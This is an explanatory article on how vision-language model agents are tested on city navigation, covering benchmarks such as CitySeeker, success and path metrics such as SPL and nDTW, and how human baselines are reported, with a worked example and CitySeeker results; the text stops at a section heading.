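# Measuring vision-language model agents on urban navigation: success metrics, human baselines and the remaining gap

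## What a city navigation test asks of a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Papers in the field also use the terms "multimodal large language model" (MLLM) and "large multimodal model" (LMM) for these systems. Urban navigation benchmarks test whether such a model can find its way to a place in a city. Researchers put the model at a starting point in a real or reconstructed city, give it a request in ordinary language and show it what a pedestrian would see from there. The model picks a direction, gets a new view and repeats this until it decides that it has arrived or runs out of moves. In several of these benchmarks, people attempt the same tasks to provide a baseline for the model's score.

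### One attempt, step by step

In *CitySeeker*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ask the model two questions at every step. Suppose the request is "I am thirsty" and the model starts at a junction. One question is whether the scene in the full panorama already meets the request. The model lists what is in view, say apartment blocks, a bookshop and a bus station, notes that none of these sells drinks, and returns 0, which means carry on. The other question is which street to take. The software cuts the panorama into one picture for each street that leaves the junction and labels them A, B and so on. Picture A shows a narrow side street without shops, and picture B shows a broad avenue lined with office buildings. The model describes both, reasons that office workers need somewhere to buy coffee, and answers B with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then moves the model about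 20 metres along the avenue and asks both questions again with new pictures.

Some steps later a convenience store appears on the right, and the model returns −1, the code for stopping. The software then compares the stopping point with a goal that the researchers marked in advance. The verdict depends on how strict a rule they apply: only the marked spot, anywhere within 50 metres of it, or any place of the requested kind. Had the model stopped at a different convenience store three streets away, only the last rule would have given it credit. (The thirst and the shop are illustrative. The choice between side street and avenue comes from the worked example in Wang and colleagues' prompt, where the traveller is hungry.)

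An episode is one attempt at the task, from a fixed start until the agent stops or runs out of actions. The step budget is the maximum number of actions allowed in an episode, which is 35 in CitySeeker. The reference path is the route that researchers treat as correct, usually the shortest from start to goal. The model does not normally see this path; researchers use it afterwards to judge the model's route.

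Step budgets are hard to compare across benchmarks because each benchmark defines a step differently. In CitySeeker, a step is a 20-metre move. In *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it is a movement of at most two seconds, a look around or an operation on a map, and the agent gets 150 steps. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) also allows 150 steps, but each is a choice of street at an intersection, on routes of about two kilometres.

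All this differs from a quiz about photographs in one respect: the model's answer determines the next question. An embodied agent is a model whose chosen action changes its position or view, and so what it sees next. Ju and colleagues write the loop in symbols:

oₜ = O(sₜ)  
mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, g)  
aₜ = π(mₜ, g)  
sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

Here s is the true state at step t, including the agent's position and the direction it faces. The model receives only an observation o, which is a street view or a map view. It combines o with its previous action, the request g and whatever it has carried over from earlier steps to form a working picture m, then uses m to choose the action a. The next state results from a and any changes in the city meanwhile (ξ), such as a road closure.

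Nobody can inspect m, because it describes what the model retains rather than a component of the model, but the experimenter does control what goes into it. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues keep every step independent to isolate spatial reasoning. At each junction the agent receives its current heading but no record of earlier junctions, so it cannot detect that it is walking in circles.

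A wrong answer about one photograph costs one mark. A wrong turn costs more, since every later picture then comes from the wrong street.

### Three ways to build the city

CitySeeker represents a city as a graph of street-view panoramas from Google and Baidu, linked by the moves that the software permits. This format preserves the real shopfronts, lettering and street layout, and it works wherever camera cars have been, so one benchmark can cover both Beijing and London. The agent jumps from panorama to panorama, so whatever happens between them is lost. Cars and people are frozen, and nothing physical can block the way. Dalal and colleagues give the agent even less to see, with pictures only at intersections. They also had to remove dead ends and add missing return links, because Google's data sometimes connected two points in only one direction.

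Linked 360-degree video restores some of the motion. *360CityArena* (Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues, 2026) uses 602 video segments covering 85 streets in Tokyo's Akihabara district, with each street filmed once in each direction. The agent travels along these recordings, sees people and vehicles move as they did during filming, and chooses a branch where recordings meet. The network has 193 nodes and 305 connections, or about three exits per node.

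Video keeps the photographic detail, but it confines the agent to the camera's path, and the recorded passers-by cannot react to the agent. Somebody also has to film every street, and the filmed area here measures roughly 750 by 650 metres. The view can jump where one recording switches to another. Watanabe and colleagues found that these transitions made up 11.3% of all actions and were not unusually common among failures of action or exploration, which suggests that the jumps have little effect on the results.

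A continuous 3D simulator uses a geometric model of the city instead of photographs. Ju and colleagues load the Hong Kong government's three-dimensional map, a textured surface reconstructed from aerial images, into the game engine Unity. The agent both sees this surface and collides with it, so it cannot walk through walls. It can go anywhere its body fits, including off the pavement, because the software records departures from the official pedestrian network but does not prevent them. Unlike with a fixed set of photographs, experimenters can also bring on dusk or rain, add a crowd or close a road halfway through a route while leaving everything else unchanged.

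Simulators differ in how much of a real place they reproduce. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) modelled a 2.8 by 2.4 kilometre business district of Beijing in *EmbodiedCity*, with about 200 buildings and 100 streets. They built the model by hand from street-view references and added simulated traffic and pedestrians. Their agents are drones and vehicles that take continuous commands, such as a target velocity or a steering angle.

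*SimWorld-Robotics* (Zhuang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses computer-generated cities. A program lays out roads, adds buildings, then benches and parked cars, and finally traffic, and it can generate as many cities as needed. This is useful for testing because no model can have learned the streets of a newly generated city from the web. However, the city's regularities all come from the generator's rules, not from people's decisions, such as opening a shop where customers pass.

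Researchers disagree about how real these simulators look. Gao and colleagues give EmbodiedCity the top visual mark in their comparison, the same mark as platforms built on street photographs. Zhuang and colleagues list it as not photorealistic, and Watanabe and colleagues rate its photorealism as low. Each team gives its own platform the top mark, so the comparisons are probably more useful for plain facts, such as whether movement is continuous, than for judging appearance.

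The test environment determines which failures are possible. In a simulator, an agent can have the right destination and general direction but still fail because it gets stuck behind a hedge. This can't happen on a street-view graph, so a low score there must come from errors in perception, knowledge, memory, choosing moves or deciding when to stop.

### Four kinds of request

Following turn-by-turn directions requires the least knowledge of cities. An agent told to go straight on to the fountain, turn right and continue to the McDonald's has to recognise each landmark, carry out each turn and keep track of its place in the directions. Zhuang and colleagues make this easier by pairing each instruction with a picture of what the robot should see once it has complied, and by giving the next instruction only when the current one is complete. They build their routes from four types of instruction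 (face a given way, follow the road, turn at an intersection, reach the destination). The difficulty is in matching words and pictures to a three-dimensional scene and, in the harder tasks, getting past obstacles, pedestrians and traffic.

Dalal and colleagues name a landmark as the destination, such as One World Trade Center in New York, but give the model no map or directions. General knowledge of cities doesn't help much, because the model has to recall where that particular landmark is. It also has to work out its own location from street signs and familiar buildings.

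Ju and colleagues give the agent a map that marks its position but never a computed route, so the agent relies less on recall and more on matching the map to the street. Watanabe and colleagues run landmark searches with the destination given either as a name or as a photograph, which shows colours, signs and surroundings that a name leaves out.

An agent asked to find a category of place, such as the nearest petrol station, may have many possible destinations and need not know any of them in advance. Brahmbhatt and Hays (2017) posed this problem in *DeepNav*, years before it was used to test general-purpose VLMs. Their agent moved over a street-view graph without a map, its own location or the destination's location. It searched for one of five destinations: a Bank of America, a church, a petrol station, a high school or a McDonald's. A random walk would eventually reach one, but to get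 there sooner the agent has to judge from a street's appearance what probably lies further along it.

A request with an implicit need states the need without naming a place that would meet it, so the model must work out what to look for before it starts looking. For thirst, Wang and colleagues accept nine kinds of place, including convenience stores, cafés, vending machines and water fountains. For somewhere to work with Wi-Fi, they accept cafés, libraries, bookshops and McDonald's.

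CitySeeker uses "implicit" more broadly than we do here, applying it to all of its requests. These include "Please find the nearest Starbucks", which we class as a request for a category of place. The distinction affects how to interpret the scores, because a model can do well on Starbucks requests without inferring anything about what people need.

To check whether the accepted answers reflect more than the designers' own ideas, Wang and colleagues asked 120 people in several world regions which of 50 kinds of place would meet each of ten needs. They report average agreement of 83.39% with the places on their lists and 1.90% with the others. The unweighted average of the individual figures they publish for listed places is about 76%, so the 83.39% must be weighted differently, but the gap is large either way.

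Agreement varied widely within the lists, however. About 92% of respondents would take a thirsty person to a convenience store, but only 45% would choose a shopping mall. Bubble tea shops averaged 63%, with a spread of nearly 30 percentage points between regions. The lists seem to reflect judgments that most people share, though some of them vary by region.

### Urban commonsense and its neighbours

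Urban commonsense is everyday knowledge of what city places offer and where they tend to be. For example, someone looking for a restroom can look for a McDonald's, which usually has one, and someone looking for a cinema can expect that it may be inside a shopping mall. Brahmbhatt and Hays relied on the second sort of knowledge, about where places tend to be. They argued that cities share a structure, with restaurants in business districts and petrol stations near motorway exits, and they tested their networks in four cities held out from training, where memory of particular streets could not help.

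Earlier work had suggested that such structure is visible in ordinary street scenes. *Looking Beyond the Visible Scene* (Khosla and An, 2014) showed that an algorithm could predict the distance to a McDonald's or a hospital from scenes far away from one. According to MIT News, people generally beat the algorithm at walking through street view to the nearest McDonald's in as few steps as possible, but the algorithm consistently beat people at picking which of two photographs was closer to a McDonald's. Having the right associations and using them well on a walk are evidently different skills, and a low navigation score alone does not show which of them is missing.

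Knowledge of a particular city is separate from general knowledge, such as what a café sells. In the tests by Dalal and colleagues, GPT-5 without special prompting reached its destination in 54% of episodes in New York, 11% in Vienna, 10% in Tokyo and 7% in São Paulo. What a café sells hardly varies between those cities, but the model's recall of their streets probably does. New York's regular grid and smaller number of decisions per route (44 on average, against 80 in Tokyo) must also account for some of the difference.

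Reading signs is also a separate skill. Dalal and colleagues trace some of the Tokyo failures to Japanese characters on signs, which kept the model from working out where it was. In CitySeeker, Wang and colleagues describe models that overlook the sign of the place they are searching for, which is a failure of perception, and a model that recognises a Starbucks but does not consider that it might have Wi-Fi, which is a failure of common sense.

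The last related ability is keeping track of position, which a model can do poorly even when it sees well. Ju and colleagues asked models to identify things in their surroundings and, separately, to say in which direction visible places lay relative to their own heading. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 82.5% of the recognition questions correctly but 23.3% of the orientation questions, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such a model could know that cafés sell drinks and read a café's sign from across the road, but still walk the wrong way.

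## How arrival, route-following and human performance are measured

Most of the measures in urban benchmarks date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers were training small, specialised networks to navigate scanned houses and street-view graphs, usually by following written directions. Researchers have since applied them to VLMs and to open-ended search, where some of the measures fit less well.

### Where the agent stops

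By 2018 so many teams were scoring navigation in their own way that a working group met to agree on common rules. Its recommendations appear in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Some teams had been ending the episode and recording a success as soon as the agent came close to the goal, but the group objected that the agent might have stumbled on it. The group recommended that the agent use a special action, DONE, to declare its search over. The software then checks the agent's position at that moment, and an agent that never produces DONE fails however close it came. The group also recommended measuring closeness along the shortest walkable path, because an agent can be a few metres from the goal with a wall in between.

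CitySeeker's proximity rule follows the advice about distance, but the benchmark seems to be looser about stopping. Wang and colleagues include two baselines that involve no understanding. One picks a random direction at every step and the other always goes forward. Both average 35 steps, the whole budget, so they never stop on their own. They would score zero under the 2018 rule, but here they score 13.9% and 7.2% on proximity success. The software must therefore be scoring the agent's position when its moves run out.

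Each success measure is 1 for an episode if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the published figure is the average over all episodes. Let e be the node where the agent ends, g the goal node, d a distance threshold, C the set of nodes that have a place of the requested kind, and dist the walking distance between two nodes.

exact success: e = g  
proximity success: dist(e, g) ≤ d  
category success: e ∈ C  
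oracle success: dist(q, g) ≤ d for at least one node q on the agent's route

An agent that achieves exact success also meets the proximity and category rules, but an agent can meet either of those rules without the other. If it stops 40 metres from the marked café with no café beside it, it meets only the proximity rule. If it stops at a different café across town, it meets only the category rule.

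The threshold d varies widely. Anderson and colleagues set a default of twice the width of the agent's body, or 0.4 metres in their example scenarios. *VLN-MME* (2025), a test of multimodal models on indoor routes, uses 3 metres. Wang and colleagues use 50 metres, two and a half times the spacing of their nodes, arguing that a shop is often visible from several nearby nodes.

Oracle success scores the agent by the point on its route closest to the goal, wherever it stopped. *VLN-MME* describes it as the success rate under an optimal stopping policy. The 2018 group did not want this as a main score, but it is useful alongside one. The difference between oracle and proximity success is the share of episodes in which the agent came near the goal and then left. Oracle success needs careful interpretation when step budgets are large, since an agent that wanders through every street in the district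 will eventually pass the goal.

Researchers also report the average final distance to the goal, which needs no threshold, but an agent can do well on this metric by hardly moving. In CitySeeker, the small open model Llava-Qwen2-7B takes about five steps per episode and has the lowest average final distance of any model, 98.1, compared with 143.5 for the human participants. It also has the lowest proximity success of any model, 6.9%.

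On very long routes a single verdict at the end gives little information, which is why Ju and colleagues also rescore theirs by checkpoint.

### How directly the agent got there

Anderson and colleagues wanted one summary number that reflects both arrival and efficiency. They proposed success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. For episode i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A failed episode contributes 0, while a successful one contributes 1 if the agent took the shortest path and 0.5 if it walked twice as far as necessary.

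An SPL of 0.5 can describe an agent that reaches the goal by the shortest path in half its episodes and fails in the rest, or one that always succeeds but walks twice the shortest distance. SPL is therefore best read alongside the success rate. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average directness of the successful routes, which is 1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

The working group expected an SPL of 0.5 to be good in a complex, unfamiliar environment and suggested calibrating this by measuring people on the same episodes. This calibration matters a lot for city search because ℓ is the distance walked by someone who already knows where the café is, and a person who has to look for it will rarely walk so short a route.

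### Whether the agent took the described route

SPL does not account for which streets the agent took, which is a problem if the agent was asked to follow directions. In *Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018), the agent follows written directions through a graph of 29,641 New York panoramas, then locates a hidden teddy bear in the final panorama. The directions average about 90 words and refer to things like traffic lights, awnings and rubbish bins, because the rules forbade writers to use street names or any other text in the images.

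The navigation part counts as complete if the agent stops at the goal panorama or one directly next to it. Chen and colleagues also report the average remaining distance, counted in panoramas, and a new measure that compares the route itself with the reference path. This is success weighted by edit distance:

SED = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · (1 − lev(Rᵢ, Qᵢ) / max(|Rᵢ|, |Qᵢ|))

R is the reference path and Q is the agent's route, each written as a list of panoramas, with lengths |R| and |Q|. The Levenshtein distance, lev, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Chen and colleagues designed SED for tasks "where a specific correct path exists". Its weakness is that it counts only exact panorama matches, so an agent that walks just beside the reference path is penalised as much as one that walks through another neighbourhood.

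Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, showed how badly SPL can mislead when there are directions to follow. In their illustration the directions describe a winding route. An agent that ignores them and heads straight for the end gets a perfect SPL of 1.0, while an agent that stays close to the described route gets 0.17. Their own measure, coverage weighted by length score (CLS), reverses the order, with 0.23 for the shortcut and 0.87 for the faithful route. It is the product of two parts:

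CLS = PC · LS  
PC = (1/|R|) Σ exp(−dist(r, Q) / d), summed over the nodes r of the reference path  
LS = E / (E + |E − P|), where E = PC · (length of the reference path) and P is the length of the agent's route

Path coverage, PC, measures how near the agent came to each node of the reference path, giving less credit as the distance grows. The length score, LS, lowers the result if the agent walked much more or less than that coverage required. Jain and colleagues also used CLS to check whether agents were using the directions. On long, winding routes, an agent trained only to reach goals scored 20.4% whether it received the full directions or only their last five tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent trained on CLS itself dropped from 34.6% to 25.3% when it received only those five tokens, so it had been using some of the earlier text.

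CLS is also flawed, because it ignores the order in which an agent visits places. If the reference path visits a, b, c and then a again, an agent that goes a, c, b, a can get a full score. In *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that should pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. If it went to the bedroom first, it would not yet have the newspaper to leave there.

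Their remedy uses dynamic time warping (DTW), an established technique in speech processing for comparing sequences of unequal length. Applied to two routes, it works as follows:

1. Pair the first node of the agent's route with the first node of the reference path, and the last with the last.
2. In between, advance one node along either route, or one node along both, and pair the nodes you have reached. Going back or skipping a node is not allowed, but one node can have several partners.
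3. Add up the distances between the partners.
4. Find the pairing with the smallest total. That total is DTW(R, Q).

A computer can find the smallest total without trying every pairing. It fills in a grid with a row for each reference node and a column for each node on the agent's route. Each cell holds the distance between its two nodes plus the smallest total among the neighbouring cells above, to the left and diagonally above left. The last cell then contains the smallest total for the two full routes.

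The total grows with the length of the route, so Ilharco and colleagues normalise it:

nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

Here |R| is the number of nodes on the reference path and d is the distance threshold for success. An exact match scores 1 and larger deviations bring the score towards 0, so nDTW cannot exceed 1, although CitySeeker reports values above 1 under the same name. SDTW is nDTW multiplied by success (1 or 0), so it is zero for every failed episode.

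### Four walks to a café

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a café on a small street graph with nodes 20 metres apart. The marked café is 10 steps east of the start, along one long side of a block that measures 200 by 40 metres. The agent can also reach it in 14 steps by walking round the other side of the block. Another café, 12 steps west of the start, is a valid answer but not the marked one. The threshold d is 50 metres.

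The first of four agents, the detour agent, goes round the block and stops at the marked café after 14 steps. The early stopper follows the reference path but stops after eight steps, 40 metres short, where there is no café. The westbound agent walks to the other café and stops there. The overshooter follows the reference path exactly but continues past the marked café and stops 60 metres beyond it.

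| Measure | Detour | Early stopper | Westbound | Overshooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proximity success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Category success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oracle success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance to goal | 0 m | 40 m | 440 m | 60 m |
| SPL | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| SED | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| CLS | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| nDTW | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
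| SDTW | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

(SPL, SED and SDTW use proximity success here. Distances are walking distances.)

The overshooter's first 11 nodes coincide with the 11 nodes of the reference path and add nothing to its DTW. Its three nodes beyond the café pair with the goal, at distances of 20, 40 and 60 metres, so its DTW is 120 metres. Dividing by 11 × 50 = 550 gives 0.218, so its nDTW is exp(−0.218) = 0.80. For the early stopper, the last two reference nodes pair with the place where it stopped, at 20 and 40 metres, so its DTW is 60 metres and its nDTW is 0.90.

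The detour agent is the only one that reaches the marked café and stops there, yet its nDTW is 0.07. The middle of its route is 240 metres on foot from the middle of the reference path, and the pairing of points with the smallest total distance adds up to 1,480 metres. The two streets are only 40 metres apart in a straight line. With straight-line distances, which Ilharco and colleagues allow for some applications, DTW falls to 480 metres and nDTW rises to 0.42.

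The early stopper gets a perfect SPL because stopping within 50 metres of the destination counts as success, and the cap in the formula means it loses nothing for walking less than the shortest path. Under exact success, its SPL would be zero.

The detour and westbound agents both stop at a café, which would satisfy someone who just wants a coffee, but nDTW ranks them last. That ranking would make more sense if the request had been "go straight along this street until you reach the café", because the overshooting agent followed nearly all of that instruction and the other two ignored it from the first step.

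The evidence for nDTW comes from route-following tasks. Ilharco and colleagues showed nine people sets of five routes, with one reference path per set, and asked which route they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow the reference. For each set, they compared how well pairs of measures matched the person's ranking. nDTW did better than CLS in 162 sets and worse in 46. SDTW did better than SPL in 219 and worse in 17. This is good evidence that nDTW and SDTW capture what people want from a robot following a prescribed route, but the study didn't test what people want when they ask for the nearest café and don't care how the robot finds it.

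In open search, the agent also has no way of knowing the reference path. Looking down a side street and coming back is often sensible if you don't know where the cafés are, but every step adds to DTW. SPL penalises the detour less severely, since it counts only the extra distance and accepts any route of the same length. For search tasks, success and SPL together with human results on the same episodes are probably the most informative measures, with nDTW used to describe where the agent went.

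Metric definitions also vary between papers, so scores with the same name on the same dataset may not be comparable. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still gives the 2019 formula for nDTW, averaged over episodes. *Mem4Nav* (2025), which tests a memory system on Touchdown, leaves out the threshold and divides DTW by L alone. If L is the length of the reference path in metres, the overshooter would score 0.55 instead of 0.80. If L is the number of nodes, it would score close to zero. *Mem4Nav* also defines task completion as stopping within 3 metres of the goal, whereas Chen and colleagues accept the neighbouring panoramas.

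### Scores above the floor

Whether a 20% success rate is good depends on how often an agent can succeed without understanding anything. In Touchdown, that rate is practically zero. On the test routes, moving at random completes 0.2% of the tasks, and always going forward or stopping immediately completes none. Chen and colleagues' best navigation model completed 10.7%, so almost all of its success must be due to something it had learned.

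On CitySeeker, by contrast, random choices already reach 13.9% on proximity success. When Wang and colleagues widen the success circle from 40 to 60 metres, their best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rises from 17.7% to 24.9%, but random choice rises from 8.8% to 19.2%. The wider circle therefore raises the model's score but shrinks its lead over chance from about 9 points to about 6.

A floor-adjusted score takes this into account:

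floor-adjusted score = (model − floor) / (human − floor)

The adjusted score is 0 for a model that only matches the floor and 1 for a model that matches people, though it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. At 50 metres, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 21.1%, people score 30.1% and random choice, used here as the floor, scores 13.9%. The model's raw score is 70% of the human score, but its adjusted score is only (21.1 − 13.9) / (30.1 − 13.9), or 0.44.

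The result changes to 0.61 if the floor is the forward-only baseline of 7.2%. The higher floor seems better because the floor should include everything an agent can score without looking at the pictures, and random choice alone scores 13.9%. The floor also has to fit the measure. For distance to the goal in Touchdown, the natural comparison is an agent that never moves, which ends 27.0 panoramas away on average. The best model ends 19.5 away, and the agent that always goes forward ends 53.1 away.

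The chance of guessing correctly also varies between visual question-answering benchmarks. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined questions from ten benchmarks in which a guess is right between 20% and 50% of the time, depending on the number of options. It cut every question to two options so that the results could be pooled. Nobody can equalise chance between street networks in this way, so navigation researchers have to measure how often an agent would succeed by chance and subtract that rate.

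The adjustment magnifies errors in the human figure. If the true human rate in CitySeeker were 3 points lower than 30.1%, the adjusted score would rise from 0.44 to 0.55, and if it were 3 points higher, the score would fall to 0.38. When people barely beat the floor, the score is meaningless because its denominator is close to zero.

### What a human baseline has to state

Chen and colleagues report that people complete the full Touchdown task, following the directions and finding the teddy bear, 92% of the time. Their best combination of models completes it 4.5% of the time. The human figure covers only directions that at least one worker had already followed successfully, and only the 55 workers who had done more than 30 tasks. Those workers had five clicks to find the bear. Across all the directions collected, including faulty ones, the first worker to try succeeded in 80.1% of cases.

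When the gap is almost 90 points, it matters little whether the human figure is 80% or 92%. In CitySeeker, the gap between people and the best model on proximity success is only 9 points, so a similar 12-point shift in the human figure could more than double the gap or eliminate it.

Kang and colleagues measured how much test conditions can shift human accuracy. In their main experiments, people answered questions about 960 images under four conditions. They saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after seeing it. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest, and on one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people who had only glimpsed the image, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Of the 101 papers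 they checked that introduced visual question-answering benchmarks, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without stating how many people took part.

The most detailed reporting rules are in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to apply elsewhere. Its rules for human baselines draw repeatedly on 2025 work by Wei and colleagues. Under the standard, a report should state how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them. It should give their results with a measure of uncertainty and disclose any difference between the human test and the AI test. It should also describe participants' time, resources and motivation to do well. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated or badly equipped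 participants produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look better than it is.

The most important qualification to a human baseline for city navigation is how familiar the participants were with the place. A resident looking for a café may simply remember one, while a visitor has to search, so comparing a model with residents tests something different from comparing it with visitors. Reports should state whether participants had lived in the city or visited it, and whether they had already done other episodes in the same streets, since someone on their tenth episode in a district has learned part of its layout. They should also state how many attempts people had at each episode and which counted, because a second attempt involves hardly any searching.

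The interface people use in a navigation test may affect their scores. Kang and colleagues found that people scored at most 60.6% on questions from V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, although the published human score is 98.95%. The two tests used different formats, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to make out on their fixed-size display. Shop signs down the street raise the same issue, so a navigation study should report whether people could zoom in and turn freely, whether the model received images at a comparable resolution, and whether maps and compass headings were provided.

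Wang and colleagues gave their participants the same 35 steps as the models and set up the human platform to match the model environment, but the tests still differed in memory. People remember the street they have just walked down, while the models had no memory in the main experiment, so part of the human lead may come from memory. A disclosure rule like McCaslin and colleagues' would make this difference visible.

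Reports should also identify which episodes people attempted. Human testing is expensive, and researchers often give people a shorter test than the model. If people attempt only a sample of the episodes, the model's score and the floor should come from the same sample, because routes differ so much in length and difficulty.

A human success rate of 30% over 100 independent episodes has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%. But episodes by the same person are not independent, since a good navigator does well on most of theirs. Ten people who walk 100 episodes each therefore provide less information than 1,000 people who walk one each. The interval should reflect the number of people as well as the number of episodes, for example by resampling whole participants. Readers can do this themselves if the report gives each person's score.

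## CitySeeker: strict and lenient scores for finding what a person needs

CitySeeker reports exact, proximity and category success for the same episodes, along with scores for people and for two policies that ignore the images. Readers can therefore see how much the gap between people and models depends on how success is defined. Wang and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

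### From street panoramas to test episodes

Wang and colleagues report placing a node every 20 metres along streets in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu, Hong Kong, London and New York, and collecting 41,128 panoramas. The actual spacing seems tighter. In their example runs, the coordinates of neighbouring nodes are about 12 metres apart in London, 13 or 14 in New York and 17 in Shanghai. At those distances, 35 steps cover roughly 420 to 600 metres, compared with 700 at 20-metre spacing.

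CitySeeker then linked each café, bank or bus stop to all nodes within 50 metres of it. Most places came from the map companies' records. A VLM also searched the panoramas for things that maps leave out, such as food stalls, and people checked what it found. The link depends only on distance, so a café round the corner can count as present at a node where it isn't visible.

CitySeeker also defines which places satisfy each request. Some requests, such as "Please find the nearest bank", state the kind of place directly. For a romantic restaurant or an accessible entrance, the matches come from searching map companies' descriptions of places. For needs such as thirst, and for places that often have no sign of their own, CitySeeker uses manually written lists of acceptable places. The list for a restroom, for example, includes public toilets, subway stations, shopping malls, McDonald's and KFC.

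The survey, in which agreement averaged 83.39%, covered only some of these lists. Its 120 participants (30 from North America, 40 from Asia, 30 from Europe and 20 from elsewhere) judged the lists for ten needs, such as hunger, thirst and feeling unwell, but not those for restrooms, cinemas or cash machines.

Even among the ten, the list for someone who has "run out of phone credit" and needs to recharge it looks doubtful. About 94% of participants would send this person to a mobile phone shop, but only 62% to a café and 45% to a KFC. Cafés and libraries, which are also on the list, make more sense for someone with a flat battery than for someone topping up an account. If the marked goal is a library, a model that walks past it to look for a phone shop fails for a reason that has little to do with urban commonsense.

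To create an episode, the software picks a starting point that isn't too close to a suitable place, then calculates the shortest path to a node that has one. Wang and colleagues kept paths of 5 to 25 steps. They checked by hand that the target was at least indirectly visible from the last node and that no other suitable place came earlier on the path. This left 6,440 routes averaging about 18 steps, from which they sampled 1,257 for the test set.

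An agent on an average route has about 17 spare steps, enough to walk eight steps down a wrong street and come back. On a 25-step route, it can walk only five steps down a wrong street and still have enough left to come back and finish.

### Two prompts and no memory

At every node, the model answers one prompt about whether to stop and, if it continues, a second about which direction to take. The second prompt includes an instruction to go forward, left or right, and to turn back only if nothing better is available. This discourages the model from moving back and forth between two nodes, but also from correcting a wrong turn, which it cannot remember making.

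Both answers have to follow a fixed format. If the software can't parse an answer, it substitutes action 0, which means "continue" in the stop prompt. A model that finds the right café but formats its answer incorrectly therefore keeps moving.

One printed example shows GPT-4o deciding when to stop as it looks for a restroom in New York. At step 5 it mentions a McDonald's, notes that it sees no restroom and moves on. At step 6 it describes a McDonald's "which may have restrooms" in two of the street views, but still concludes overall that nothing suggests a restroom. At step 7 it decides that the McDonald's will do, and stops. The three nodes span about 27 metres. Someone who needed a restroom could have stopped at any of them, but at most one would count as an exact success.

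### Scores under three rules

| | Exact | Proximity (50 m) | Category | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | 30.1% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.6% | 21.1% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 2.5% | 19.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 2.2% | 18.1% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 17.9% | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.8% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 12.1% |
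| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 12.3% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Random choice | 0.7% | 13.9% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Always forward | 0.2% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Wang and colleagues tested 27 models. The table lists the six with the highest proximity success, plus GPT-4o-mini, which has the highest category success of any model. People lead on all four measures.

With 1,257 episodes, sampling error on proximity success is about two points either way. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's seven-point lead over random choice is well outside that margin, but its two-point lead over InternVL3-38B could be due to chance. The leading models differ even less on exact success. Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached the marked node in 32 episodes, o4-mini in 33 and GPT-4o in 30, compared with 9 for random choice.

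All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published CitySeeker scores for newer ones. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested 23 VLMs on 282 tasks in Google Street View, some of which require the agent to work out where it is and others to explore the streets for information. The agents did worse than expert players, whose results came from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places from street views. Faulty reasoning about navigation was the main cause of failure. These results suggest that exploration is still hard for VLMs, but they can't be used to predict a current model's CitySeeker score, because the tasks are different and the human standard is much higher.

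Different models also do better in different cities. With English prompts, Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 26% proximity success in Beijing and 15% in New York, whereas GPT-4o-mini reached 7% and 13%. Wang and colleagues repeated these runs with Chinese prompts to see whether language explained the difference. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did slightly worse in both cities, and GPT-4o-mini did not improve in Beijing, so language is probably not the main cause. They suspect geographic bias in the training data. The comparison between the two models is uncertain, however, because their Beijing percentages appear to come from different numbers of episodes (185 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 123 for GPT-4o-mini).

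### Why lenient scoring brings models closer to people

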